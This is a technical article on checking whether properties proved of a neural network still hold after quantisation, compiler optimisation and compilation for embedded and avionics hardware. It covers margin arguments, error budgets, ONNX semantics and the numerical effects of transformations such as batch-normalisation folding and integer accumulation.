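# Checking that properties proved of a neural network survive quantisation, optimisation and compilation to embedded devices

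## From a proved network to code on a small device

Neural network verification means proving that a network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. The proof usually treats the network as a function over the real numbers. But a hearing aid or flight computer runs machine code that works on integers or floating-point numbers, and several tools have rewritten the network to save memory, time and energy. Checking whether the proof still holds for that machine code is a separate problem that requires methods from compiler theory and numerical analysis as well as machine learning.

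The *trained model* is the network as it leaves training, on which the property is first checked. The *target model* is the network as it runs on the device, including the code, compiler settings, number formats and hardware. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, use "target model" in this wide sense for helicopter avionics, where a certification authority has to accept the argument that the model's semantics are preserved. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the difference between the two models the implementation gap, and observes that most publications in the field assume that a guarantee for the trained model also holds for the target model.

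### Networks, properties and verifiers

A network is a composition of simpler functions, its layers:

f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

Most layers either multiply the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and add a constant vector, or apply a fixed non-linear function to each element. The most common such function is ReLU, which returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights stay constant after training, so f is an ordinary function with an explicit formula.

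A *property* of a network f is a statement that every input in a set D_in yields an output in a set D_out. The best-studied property is the robustness of a classifier, a network that has one output per class and chooses the class with the largest output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness around an input c as the requirement that ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x) = argmax f(c), which means that no change to c of size ε or less may alter the chosen class.

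A verifier takes a network and a property and answers true, false or unknown. It is *sound* if it never accepts a false property, and *complete* if, given enough time, it accepts every true one. Either quality is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a program is complete if it searches for a violating input and answers "true" whenever it finds none. Such a program can miss a violation, so nobody should rely on it for flight safety.

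### A two-input example

The following network is small enough to check by hand, and later sections use it again. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [0, 1].

- h1 = ReLU(0.62·x1 − 0.35·x2)
- h2 = ReLU(−0.48·x1 + 0.81·x2)
- y = 0.7·h1 + 0.55·h2 + 0.1

The property is y ≤ 0.546 for every input in the square.

The proof rests on convexity. ReLU of a linear expression is a convex function, and a sum of convex functions with positive weights is convex again. The output weights 0.7 and 0.55 are positive, so y is convex in (x1, x2). Every point of the square is a weighted average of the four corners, and a convex function at such an average never exceeds its largest corner value. It is enough to evaluate the corners:

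| (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0 | 0.534 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.5455 |
| (1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.4705 |

The maximum is 0.5455, so the property holds. The *margin*, which is how far the worst output a proof allows is from violating the property, is 0.0005.

Real networks mix positive and negative output weights and have far too many corners to check, so verifiers use other methods. *Bound propagation* passes a set of possible values through the network layer by layer to enclose all its outputs. In its simplest form, the set is one interval per neuron. Here the expression inside h1 ranges over [−0.35, 0.62] and the one inside h2 over [−0.48, 0.81], so h1 ≤ 0.62, h2 ≤ 0.81 and y ≤ 0.434 + 0.4455 + 0.1 = 0.9795. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the intervals don't capture that h1 is large only when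 x1 is large, which is when h2 is small. A verifier that stopped here would have to answer "unknown" about a true property, so plain interval propagation is sound but incomplete.

*Branch and bound* repairs this by splitting the problem until the bounds suffice. Both ReLUs are unstable, meaning their arguments can take either sign over the square, so the verifier can split on the signs. If h1 is zero, then y ≤ 0.55·0.81 + 0.1 = 0.5455. If h1 is active and h2 is zero, then y ≤ 0.7·0.62 + 0.1 = 0.534. If both are active, then y equals 0.17·x1 + 0.2005·x2 + 0.1, which is at most 0.4705. The cases cover the whole square, and each bound is below 0.546. The last case works only because the verifier carried linear expressions through the network, as the leading tools do, instead of the bare intervals used in the first attempt. With k unstable neurons there can be 2^k cases, and Manino and colleagues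 note that the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties.

An *SMT solver* is a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, bit strings or arrays can be satisfied. The engineer gives it the input ranges, the equations of all the layers and the negated property, here y > 0.546. If no assignment satisfies all of these, the property is proved. This encoding is exact, so the method is sound and complete as long as the solver is correct, but it scales poorly to large networks.

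*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading method is linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, on networks ranging from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Size alone therefore does not prevent verification of microcontroller networks.

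The arithmetic is less settled. The organisers re-ran each reported violation in one fixed version of a reference program, ONNX Runtime, and had to set up a separate class for those that violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Near the boundary, the verdict depends on how the software rounds, even on server hardware and before the network has been made smaller.

### The route from model file to machine code

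Developers train the network in a framework such as PyTorch or Keras. An exporter then writes it to an exchange file, commonly in the ONNX format. The file holds a graph. Its nodes are operators such as matrix multiplication, convolution and ReLU, its edges are the arrays of numbers passed between them, and its constants are the weights. For the two-input example, the graph would contain a multiplication by a 2×2 matrix, a ReLU, a second multiplication and the addition of 0.1.

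Verifiers usually read this file and a second one that states the property in a language called VNN-LIB. Neither format has defined the arithmetic very precisely. ONNX still has no formal semantics. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no way to state a number type, so a solver could reason about real numbers while the device computed in floating point. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds a type to every declared input and output.

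Valot and colleagues always had to adjust their models before the C generators they tried, onnx2c and ACETONE, could process the exported ONNX files, because the files contained operators or settings the generators did not support. For a recurrent network that estimates aircraft weight, no generator they considered supported the central operator, so they rebuilt the model by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. Each such adjustment produces a network that has not yet been verified.

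A deep-learning compiler reads the exchange file and translates it into an *intermediate representation* (IR), a form of the program between the model file and machine code. It usually works through several IRs in turn. The graph-level IR still consists of whole operators. At this level, the compiler computes constant parts in advance, deletes unused ones and fuses neighbouring operators into one. *Lowering* then translates the program from one IR to a more machine-like one. In a loop-level IR, a matrix multiplication has become nested loops over individual numbers, with memory addresses attached. The example's first layer becomes two loops, one over the hidden units and one over the inputs. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026) place quantisation, the switch to low-precision numbers, among the lowering steps. Other toolchains quantise the network before passing it to the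 compiler, so each project needs to establish whether the verifier read the network before or after quantisation.

The compiler *te-comp* (Ngo, 2026) illustrates the whole route. It takes a TensorFlow Lite file with 8-bit integer weights and converts it to TOSA, a standard graph-level intermediate representation. It then fuses operators, so that a convolution, the rescaling after it and the clamping to the allowed range become a single operation. Next it plans the memory, lowers each operation to loops in which all bounds and addresses are constants, and outputs plain C. An ordinary ARM compiler turns the C into machine code and optimises it too, so the program changes again after the neural-network tools have finished.

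### Why a small memory changes the network

According to Ngo, typical ARM Cortex-M4 and M7 microcontrollers have 128 to 512 KB of SRAM, the working memory, and 512 KB to 4 MB of flash, which holds the program and the weights. The survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) reports that many small devices also have no floating-point hardware, and that models are commonly limited to 250 to 500 KB.

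One of the image classifiers in Ngo's tests has 0.74 million parameters, which take almost 3 MB as 32-bit numbers and 0.74 MB as 8-bit integers. With 8-bit parameters, the finished program, code included, fits in 816 KB of flash. The smallest chips need more compression. *Deep Microcompression* (2026) reports a network whose weights need 148,242 bytes in 32-bit floating point, and a pruned and quantised version for the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller, whose weights need 16,384 bytes. Accuracy fell from 99.42% to 98.17%. The smaller size is worth that loss to a designer, but the compressed network computes a different function, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it.

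Compilers also rearrange memory use to fit within SRAM. Each layer's output must be stored until the next layer has read it, so compilers overlap buffers whose contents are not needed at the same time and let some layers write their output over their own input. Ngo's planner cuts peak working memory by 27 to 83% compared with giving each buffer its own space. In exact arithmetic, this reuse does not change the network's output, provided the planner has correctly worked out when each value is last needed. If it has not, one layer reads numbers that another has already overwritten.

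### Floating-point and fixed-point numbers

A floating-point number has the form s·2^e, with a signed significand s and an exponent e. The common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Around 0.5455 it is about 0.00000006, far below the example's margin. At 2^24 the gap becomes 2, so 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, and subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. Szász and colleagues show that the same expression gives 1 in the 64-bit format. Because each operation rounds its result, the order in which a program adds numbers can change the sum.

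A fixed-point number is an integer with a scale shared by a group of values. With a scale of 1/128, the weight 0.62 becomes the integer 79, which represents 0.6171875. *Quantisation* replaces real or floating-point weights and activations (the values that pass between layers) with such integers, using few bits for each. Adding them is exact in any order until the sum leaves the format's range, as 127 + 1 does for signed 8-bit integers. Programs therefore add up the products of a layer in a 32-bit sum, then scale and round it back to 8 bits, which is called *requantisation*. Without floating-point hardware, the scaling is an integer multiplication followed by a shift. To scale by 0.3, a program might multiply by 77 and divide by 256, which turns 1,000 into 301 instead of 300. More bits in the multiplier reduce that error, but not the error from rounding to 8 bits. If an 8-bit output covers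 the range from 0 to 1, one step is about 0.004, or eight times the margin in the example.

The effects of these steps add up. Ngo compared the generated C code with TensorFlow Lite's own interpreter on ten networks, most of them at least 50 layers deep. During development the comparison exposed five numerical bugs in the conversion to TOSA, including wrong rounding in requantisation and in average pooling. After the bugs were fixed, the largest difference in an output was still between 2 and 9 integer steps, depending on the network, and at least 65% of output elements differed by one integer step or more. The number of correct classifications stayed the same on every network. This result is reassuring about accuracy, but it is little evidence that a proved bound still holds, because the test used only ten inputs per network and ran the code on a desktop machine in a generic build, without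 the special multiply instructions that the microcontroller version uses.

### Trusting the compiler

Compilers have bugs, so a property proved of a program's source code may not hold of the compiled code. A *verified compiler* comes with a single proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it accepts. *Translation validation* instead checks, after each run of an unproved compiler, that the output conforms to the input.

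*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that under DO-178, an aviation standard for conventional software, verification of source code does not count for the binary unless the compilation process is also certified. It also describes the use in aviation of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. CompCert's guarantee applies only to C programs free of undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array. The guarantee begins at the C source, so it does not cover the earlier steps performed by the exporter, quantiser, graph optimiser and C generator.

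## Stating what has to survive

A compiler proof such as CompCert's preserves the behaviour of a C program, whereas quantisation tools mostly aim to preserve accuracy on some test data. Before checking any tool, an engineer has to decide which relation between the trained model f and the target model g the whole toolchain must maintain. The usual candidates, from strict to loose, are these:

| Target | What has to hold | Does a property proved of f also hold of g? |
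|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact outputs | g(x) = f(x) in every bit, for every x in D_in | Yes |
| Outputs within an error bound | \|g(x) − f(x)\| ≤ δ for every x in D_in | Yes, if the margin exceeds δ |
| Same property | g(x) lies in D_out for every x in D_in | Yes, by definition |
| Same test score | g scores as well as f on a finite test set | Not necessarily |

If the network has several outputs, |g(x) − f(x)| means the largest difference in any of them.

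Bit-exactness is an error bound with δ = 0, and it implies everything below it in the table. An error bound implies the property only when f satisfies that property with enough margin. The bound also limits how far a test score can fall, but the score may still change. Neither of the last two rows implies the other. A target model of the two-input example that always returned 0.1 would satisfy y ≤ 0.546 but be useless. Conversely, a quantised classifier can keep its score on ten thousand images but lose its robustness around an input outside that set.

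Even bit-exactness is enough only if f is the function that the proof was about. If the proof assumes real arithmetic and g reproduces the training framework's outputs bit for bit, g also reproduces the framework's rounding, and the effect of that rounding still has to be bounded.

### The margin argument

Suppose a verifier has proved f(x) ≤ c − m for every x in D_in, where c is the limit in the property and m is the margin. Suppose also that |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x in D_in. Then

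g(x) ≤ f(x) + δ ≤ c − m + δ,

and the right-hand side is below c whenever m > δ. The property therefore survives. For a lower limit the signs are reversed. For a classifier the condition is twice as demanding, because the property compares two outputs and the winner can drop by δ while a rival rises by δ:

g_win(x) − g_rival(x) ≥ f_win(x) − f_rival(x) − 2δ.

So the winner's lead in the trained model has to exceed 2δ.

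In the two-input example, c is 0.546 and m is 0.0005. Computing in 32-bit floating point changes y by less than a millionth, so the property survives easily. Rounding the six weights and the constant to multiples of 1/128, with the arithmetic otherwise exact, changes the constant from 0.1 to 13/128, or 0.1015625. At the input (0, 0) both hidden units are zero and y equals the constant, so the two networks differ there by 0.0015625. Any valid δ must be at least that large, which is three times the margin, so the argument fails.

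The property nevertheless holds. The rounded output weights are still positive, so the largest output is still at a corner. It is 70/128 · 104/128 + 13/128 ≈ 0.5459, at (0, 1), which is below 0.546. So a failed margin argument is not evidence that the target model violates the property. The argument failed here because it compared the largest error, at (0, 0), with the smallest margin, at (0, 1). But at (0, 0) the output could rise by more than 0.44 without violating the property. An engineer can split D_in into parts and compare the margin with the error bound on each, compute a tighter error bound, or prove the property again on the quantised network.

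### Adding up the steps

A toolchain produces a series of networks: the trained model f_0, then perhaps an exported version f_1, a quantised version f_2, and so on to the machine code f_k. If the outputs of f_i and f_(i−1) never differ by more than δ_i, the triangle inequality gives

|f_k(x) − f_0(x)| ≤ δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_k.

With a margin of 0.0005, a project could allow an error of 0.0003 from quantisation and 0.00001 from reordered sums, and use a bit-exact C compiler that adds no error. The total of 0.00031 is within the margin. Another step with an error bound of 0.0002 would raise the total to 0.00051, which exceeds the margin.

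Each δ_i must compare the final outputs of two complete networks. An error inside one layer cannot be added to the sum directly, because later layers may enlarge it. If the device rounds its sensor readings before the network receives them, that rounding also counts as a step.

Every δ_i must also hold for every input in D_in. The largest difference that a test finds is only a lower limit on the true maximum, so if even one δ_i comes from testing, the total is an estimate rather than an upper bound, however rigorous the other bounds are. Suppose an integer sum overflows only when x1 and x2 both exceed 0.99. That region is one ten-thousandth of the square, so a test with 2,000 random inputs misses it about 82% of the time and may report a difference near zero.

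### Budgets for test scores

Valot and colleagues use a similar calculation for test scores instead of proved properties. The model's designer chooses metrics that compare predictions with the true values, and sets a limit R for each. For each metric, they then derive an *error margin* ε and a *budget*. The error margin, which is different from the margin of a property, is the largest difference allowed between the outputs of the trained and the target model. The budget is the most that differences of up to ε can worsen the metric. If the trained model meets R by at least the budget, and no output changes by more than ε, the target model also meets R.

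The derivation is simplest for the maximum error. Write t(x) for the true value. Over the test inputs,

max |t − g| ≤ max |t − f| + max |f − g|.

If the trained model's largest error is E, the target model stays within R as long as max |f − g| ≤ R − E. So ε and the budget both equal R − E. If E equals R, ε is zero and the target model must reproduce the trained model's outputs exactly. The same subtraction applies to the mean absolute error. For the aircraft-weight network, this error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which leaves 0.017.

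Metrics based on squared errors are harder. The strictest one in the study is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. If d_i is the trained model's error on test input i and e_i is the further change in the target model, the mean squared error grows by the mean of e_i² plus twice the mean of e_i·d_i. The study limits the second term to 2ε times the absolute bias, where the bias is the average of the d_i. That limit would be right if all the e_i were equal, but in the worst case each e_i has the same sign as its d_i, and the term reaches 2ε times the mean absolute error, which is larger because positive and negative errors don't cancel. For the weight estimator, the published formula gives ε = 0.008. Replacing the bias of 0.017 with the mean absolute error of 0.053 lowers ε to about 0.003.

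Classifiers have no such formula, so the study perturbs their outputs by different values of ε, tabulates how far accuracy could fall, and picks the largest ε for which the loss is acceptable. For object detectors, it moves the corners of each predicted box by ε in the direction that most reduces the overlap with the true box.

### Four levels of description

The smallest difference an implementer can achieve depends on how much of the computation the specification fixes. Valot and colleagues distinguish four semantic levels, each including the one before.

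- SL0 is the mathematical formula over real numbers or integers.
- SL1 adds the number format, such as 32-bit floating point or 8-bit integers, and says what happens when a result is outside its range.
- SL2 fixes the order of all elementary operations and the approximations used for functions such as exp and tanh.
- SL3 assigns operations and values to the hardware, including registers, special arithmetic units and the rounding mode. At this level the outputs are bit-exact.

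In the example, the line h1 = ReLU(0.62·x1 − 0.35·x2) is the whole specification at SL0. SL1 specifies that 0.62 is represented by the nearest 32-bit floating-point number. SL2 specifies which product comes first and when the subtraction happens. SL3 specifies whether the processor rounds the product before subtracting or uses a fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding at the end. The C compiler often determines which of these happens. It may also keep an intermediate result in a register wider than the memory format, or round it by moving it to memory. A specification at a higher level permits a smaller ε and uses less of the budget, but takes more work to implement.

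### Results on two helicopter networks

The study tested two networks trained in 32-bit floating point. The first estimates weight using three bidirectional LSTM layers, which process a time series forwards and backwards, and one ordinary layer. Its input is 16 time steps of 20 features, and its test set has 4,288 samples. The second estimates the loads on the aircraft using three ordinary layers with ReLU, and its test set has 2,000 samples. The error margins, set using R², are 0.008 for the weight network and 0.015 for the loads network.

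Valot and colleagues tested the reduced formats with a modified ONNX Runtime on an Intel server. They also generated C code in 32-bit floating point and ran it on an NXP T1042, a PowerPC processor for embedded systems. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model on the test set and the study's verdicts.

| Number format | Weight estimator (ε = 0.008) | Loads network (ε = 0.015) |
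|---|---|---|
| 64-bit float, server | 0.0000006, pass | not tested |
| 32-bit float, server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| 32-bit float, PowerPC | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit float | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| bfloat16 | 0.02, fail | 0.01, marked fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, marked fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
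| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

For the loads network, the study marks bfloat16 (a 32-bit float cut to 16 bits) and the 14-bit integers as failing, although their printed error of 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015, and it doesn't explain why. The errors are printed to only one significant digit, so truncation might account for the discrepancy. If the formula used the mean absolute error, the loads network's ε would also fall to roughly 0.003, and both formats would clearly fail. The other verdicts would stay the same, except that 16-bit floats would be right at the limit on the weight estimator.

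A failure here means only that the check did not establish that the format is adequate. The 12-bit network might still have an acceptable R², which can be measured on the test set.

The PowerPC figures are the study's closest match to the code that would run in flight, and 0.0000007 is more than ten thousand times smaller than the weight estimator's error margin. But the compiler ran with optimisation switched off, so it was unlikely to rearrange the arithmetic. The study did not run the reduced formats on the PowerPC, and it did not try 8-bit integers, the usual choice on microcontrollers.

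All these errors were also measured on samples of inputs. That is enough for the study's own target but not for the margin argument, because a test-set score depends only on the outputs for that set. Valot and colleagues say they used the test inputs for simplicity and leave a sound proof of ε to future research. They also suggest bounding the probability that the error exceeds ε, which would need its own sampling plan.

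A year later, largely the same group chose a stricter target. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) requires bit-exact outputs, so that accuracy measured on the trained model applies to the target model without further argument. The group compared the outputs of nine builds for two processors with those of the trained model on a test set of 2,110 samples. Eight builds matched, but a 32-bit floating-point build for the T1042 did not, because the compiler had used fused multiply-add instructions. The same compiler produced a matching build once a strict floating-point option disabled those instructions. CompCert's builds matched even at its highest optimisation setting.

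Optimised code can therefore be bit-exact, at least for this small network and these inputs. The group had made the task easier by replacing the sigmoid and ReLU inside the LSTM with a clamp between 0 and 1, which needs no exponentials. This replacement changes the function the network computes, so the clamped network would need its own proof.

Valot and colleagues (2026) also state two requirements for all inputs instead of a test set. The first, for numerical stability, is that adding the smallest representable step to every input must change the output by less than 0.001. They support this with resampling statistics, which give a confidence level but no guarantee. The second is that no intermediate result may leave its allowed range. They check this with interval bound propagation, which does cover the whole input set. Their work shows that a project can mix proof and sampling, as long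 as it keeps track of which requirements are proved and which are only sampled.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The helicopter studies refer to a concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and to a draft standard. The European standards body EUROCAE calls the standard ED-324, and its American counterpart SAE calls it ARP6983. Both documents divide the work into two phases. Developers first design, train and verify the model, then implement it on the target and verify it again. The machine learning model description, a document that must define the model unambiguously, comes between the phases.

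Valot and colleagues draw two objectives from these texts. The description must define what each operator does and the rules for combining operators, and the target model must preserve the meaning given by that description. An applicant who meets both objectives does not have to repeat on the target every check made on the trained model. In conventional avionics, applicants must verify on the target unless they can argue that results obtained elsewhere remain valid.

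The guidance sets objectives and leaves the method open, and specialists read "preserve" differently. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, take it to mean that the target must exactly reproduce the execution in the training framework, and that every step from framework to description, code and executable must preserve the model's meaning. The 2025 helicopter study accepts any difference that leaves the metrics within their limits. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), call the approach performance-based and treat safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, which is closer to a test score than to a proved property. Valot and colleagues note that one objective in EASA's paper limits verification of the implementation to the test set, and they doubt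 that this is enough.

The standard's first issue covers only supervised models that no longer learn in service, and only up to design assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. But EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the responsible working group, still listed ED-324 as a draft in December 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

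EASA is writing rules in parallel. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that the agency published a first proposal on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications and guidance on AI trustworthiness. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. An applicant in December 2026 therefore has to work from drafts and agree with the authority on what counts as preservation.

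### What ONNX leaves undefined

An error bound compares two functions, so each model file has to define exactly one, which ONNX files often fail to do. Valot and colleagues place ONNX at about SL0 and find that even at that level some operator definitions lack critical details. The format does not reach SL1 because it specifies the number type of each array but not what happens when a result doesn't fit. Two runtimes could both conform to the format yet handle the same integer overflow differently, one by wrapping around and the other by clamping.

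Some of this freedom is deliberate. If a runtime has no implementation of a function, the ONNX specification permits it to execute the function's body, a small graph of simpler operators. Another runtime may have its own fast version. Both compute the same formula, but they can round at different points.

Differences between training frameworks add to the problem. Gauffriau and colleagues give the example of max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. Keras and PyTorch can both pad the image's borders first. With a 2×2 window moving two pixels at a time, the Keras option "same" adds padding only on the right and at the bottom, whereas a padding of 1 in PyTorch adds it on all four sides. For a 3×3 image with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, Keras returns the rows 5 6 and 8 9, while PyTorch returns 1 3 and 7 9. Both results are 2×2, so an exporter that confused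 the two settings would not trigger an array-size error. The safe conversion inserts an explicit padding layer before the pooling.

Exporters do make mistakes like this. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2023) examines 200 resolved bug reports, 100 from each of two ONNX converters, and finds that the common symptoms are crashes and incorrect model behaviour. The faults tended to be in the code that translates or optimises the graph. A crash stops the project, but a converted model that runs and computes the wrong function goes unnoticed unless someone compares its outputs with the original model's.

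Gauffriau and colleagues built on the exchange format NNEF instead of ONNX, which has a less formal specification. They still had to add rules for the order of execution, which NNEF leaves implicit. Most other tools read ONNX, so a working group called SONNX has been defining a safety-related profile of it since 2024. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* names Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations ONERA and CEA among the members. Roy and colleagues note that by 2026 the group had announced no release date.

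*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public code repository derived from SONNX, specifies each operator twice in the proof tool Why3. The abstract version defines the operator mathematically, and the concrete version computes it step by step on C-like data. The developers prove that the concrete version conforms to the abstract one, then extract C code from the concrete version. Engineers could use that code as a reference for testing faster implementations. So far the only complete network in the repository is a logistic regression, a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid.

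Valot, who co-wrote a paper presenting SONNX, is also among its critics. In a 2026 paper, he, Mechouche and others call the approach promising, but object that it depends on qualified import and export tools and code generators, and that the description format is not widely used. They also warn that fixing each operator's algorithm would rule out optimisations for particular hardware and make the code much slower. For the weight estimator, they took only the trained parameters from the ONNX file and, as in the 2025 study, rebuilt the algorithm in SCADE. They relied on human inspection to check the rebuilt algorithm against the file.

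## Sorting the transformations by what they change

A toolchain may apply dozens of transformations between the trained model and the machine code. The check each one needs depends on whether it would leave the output unchanged if all arithmetic were exact, and whether it leaves the output unchanged bit for bit in the device's number format.

If the outputs agree both in exact arithmetic and bit for bit, the transformation adds nothing to the total error bound, and the engineer only has to check that the tool carried it out correctly. If they agree in exact arithmetic but not bit for bit, the two versions differ only in rounding, and the engineer also has to bound the rounding error. If they differ even in exact arithmetic, the tool has produced a different function, and the engineer has to prove the property again or bound the difference between the two functions.

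| Transformation | Same in real arithmetic? | Same in bits? | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant folding | Yes | Yes | The compiler must round as the device would |
| Loop tiling and reordering, integers | Yes | Yes | The sum must not saturate |
| Loop tiling and reordering, floating point | Yes | No | Bit-exact if every sum keeps its order |
| Operator fusion | Yes | Depends | Bit-exact if it keeps every intermediate rounding |
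| Batch-normalisation folding | Yes | No | Can fail at padded image borders |
| Fast convolution (Winograd) | Yes | No | Careful integer versions are bit-exact |
| Fused multiply-add | Yes | No | Rounds once instead of twice |
| "Fast-math" compiler flags | Yes | No | May also assume that infinities never occur |
| Another requantisation rounding rule | Yes | No | Usually one unit per operation |
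| Activation approximation | No | No | A full table for 8-bit inputs can be exact |
| Pruning | No | No | Removing weights that are already zero is exact |
| Quantisation | No | No | Exact only if every value fits the new format |

Constant folding computes an expression in advance when all its inputs are constants. If the compiler evaluates the expression in 64-bit floating point and the device would have used 32-bit, the stored constant can differ in its last bit from the value the device would have computed.

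Pruning removes weights, usually those closest to zero. In the two-input example, the smallest weight is the 0.35 in h1. Removing it raises h1 at the input (1, 1) from 0.27 to 0.62 and y from 0.4705 to 0.7155, far above the limit of 0.546. So removing even the smallest weight can break a proved property. Compression tools may also prune different weights for different devices. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) describes a framework that sets pruning and quantisation layer by layer, using running times measured on the target processor. Two processors can then receive different networks from one trained model, and each network needs its own proof.

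Approximating an activation function also changes the network, as when the helicopter team replaced the sigmoid with a clamp. But if a compiler uses a lookup table for a sigmoid with an 8-bit input, an engineer can compare all 256 entries with the correctly rounded function.

### Batch-normalisation folding

Batch normalisation is a layer that shifts and scales the outputs of the layer before it, which makes training more stable. During training, the shift and scale depend on the current batch of data. Afterwards they are constants, and tools usually merge them into a neighbouring layer.

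*Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives the derivation. Take one output y of a layer with weights w_k and constant b:

y = Σ w_k·x_k + b

The normalisation uses a mean μ, a variance σ², two trained numbers γ and β, and a small constant ε that prevents division by zero:

z = γ·(y − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

With c = γ/√(σ² + ε) and d = β − c·μ, this becomes z = c·y + d. Substituting y gives

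z = Σ (c·w_k)·x_k + (c·b + d).

A layer with weights c·w_k and constant c·b + d therefore computes z directly. The derivation uses only the rules of real arithmetic, so it holds for every input.

Rounding breaks the equality. Suppose a device rounds each result to two decimal places, with w = 0.62, x = 0.7, c = 1.3 and no additive constants. The separate layers compute 0.62·0.7 = 0.434, which rounds to 0.43, and then 1.3·0.43 = 0.559, which rounds to 0.56. The folded weight is 1.3·0.62 = 0.806, which rounds to 0.81, and the folded layer computes 0.81·0.7 = 0.567, which rounds to 0.57. The exact result is 0.5642. A discrepancy remains in 32-bit floating point, but it is far smaller.

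*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes that tools can fold the normalisation into either the previous or the next layer. Folding into the next layer can give wrong results even in real arithmetic. Suppose the normalisation adds 0.2 to each pixel of a one-dimensional image, and the next layer sums three neighbouring pixels after padding the image with zeros. The added constants should total 0.6 in the interior but only 0.4 at the border, where one of the three pixels is padding that was not normalised. The folded layer has a single constant, so it adds 0.6 everywhere.

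The order of folding and quantisation also matters. The scheme in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017), which TensorFlow Lite adopted, folds first and then quantises the folded weights. *Memory-Driven Mixed Low Precision Quantization For Enabling Deep Network Inference On Microcontrollers* (2019) warns that this order can lower accuracy when a whole layer shares one scale and has fewer than 8 bits, because folding changes the range of the weights. Suppose the weights of two output channels all have magnitude 0.5, and the channels' factors c are 1 and 0.01. Folding makes the magnitudes 0.5 and 0.005. With 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, one step is about 0.07, so every weight in the second channel rounds to zero and the channel no longer responds to its input. If the tool quantises first, both channels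 keep their weights. A proof about the quantised network is therefore valid only for the order in which the toolchain applied the two steps.

### Sums of integers

Loop tiling splits a large loop into blocks whose data fit in fast memory. This changes the order in which a program adds up the products of a layer, which can change the rounding in floating point. Integer addition has no rounding, so the order doesn't matter as long as the accumulator, the register that holds the sum, is wide enough to avoid overflow.

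*Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for an accumulator of P bits:

Σ |x_i|·|w_i| ≤ 2^(P−1) − 1.

The condition covers every partial sum in every order, because no partial sum can be larger in magnitude than the sum of all the absolute values. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) puts the limit at 131,072 products for 8-bit factors and a 32-bit accumulator. That is one too many if both factors can be −128, since 131,072 products of 16,384 add up to 2^31, just above the largest signed 32-bit value. TensorFlow Lite avoids this case because its weights are never −128. However, a program that subtracts an offset from the inputs before multiplying can have factors as large as 255, which lowers the limit to 66,311. Typical layers add up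 at most a few thousand products per output.

Overflow doesn't necessarily break the equality either. Ordinary machine addition wraps around, keeping only the lowest 32 bits of the result. This is addition modulo 2^32, which also gives the same result in any order. If the true total doesn't fit, the result is wrong, but both versions of the program produce the same wrong result. If only a partial sum overflows, the final result is correct. For example, with signed 8-bit numbers, 100 + 100 wraps to −56, and subtracting 100 gives −156, which wraps back to 100.

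This argument applies to machine instructions. In C, signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour, so the engineer has to prove that it never occurs.

Saturating addition stops at the largest or smallest value instead of wrapping, and it does depend on the order. In signed 8-bit arithmetic:

- (100 + 100) − 100 = 127 − 100 = 27
- (100 − 100) + 100 = 0 + 100 = 100

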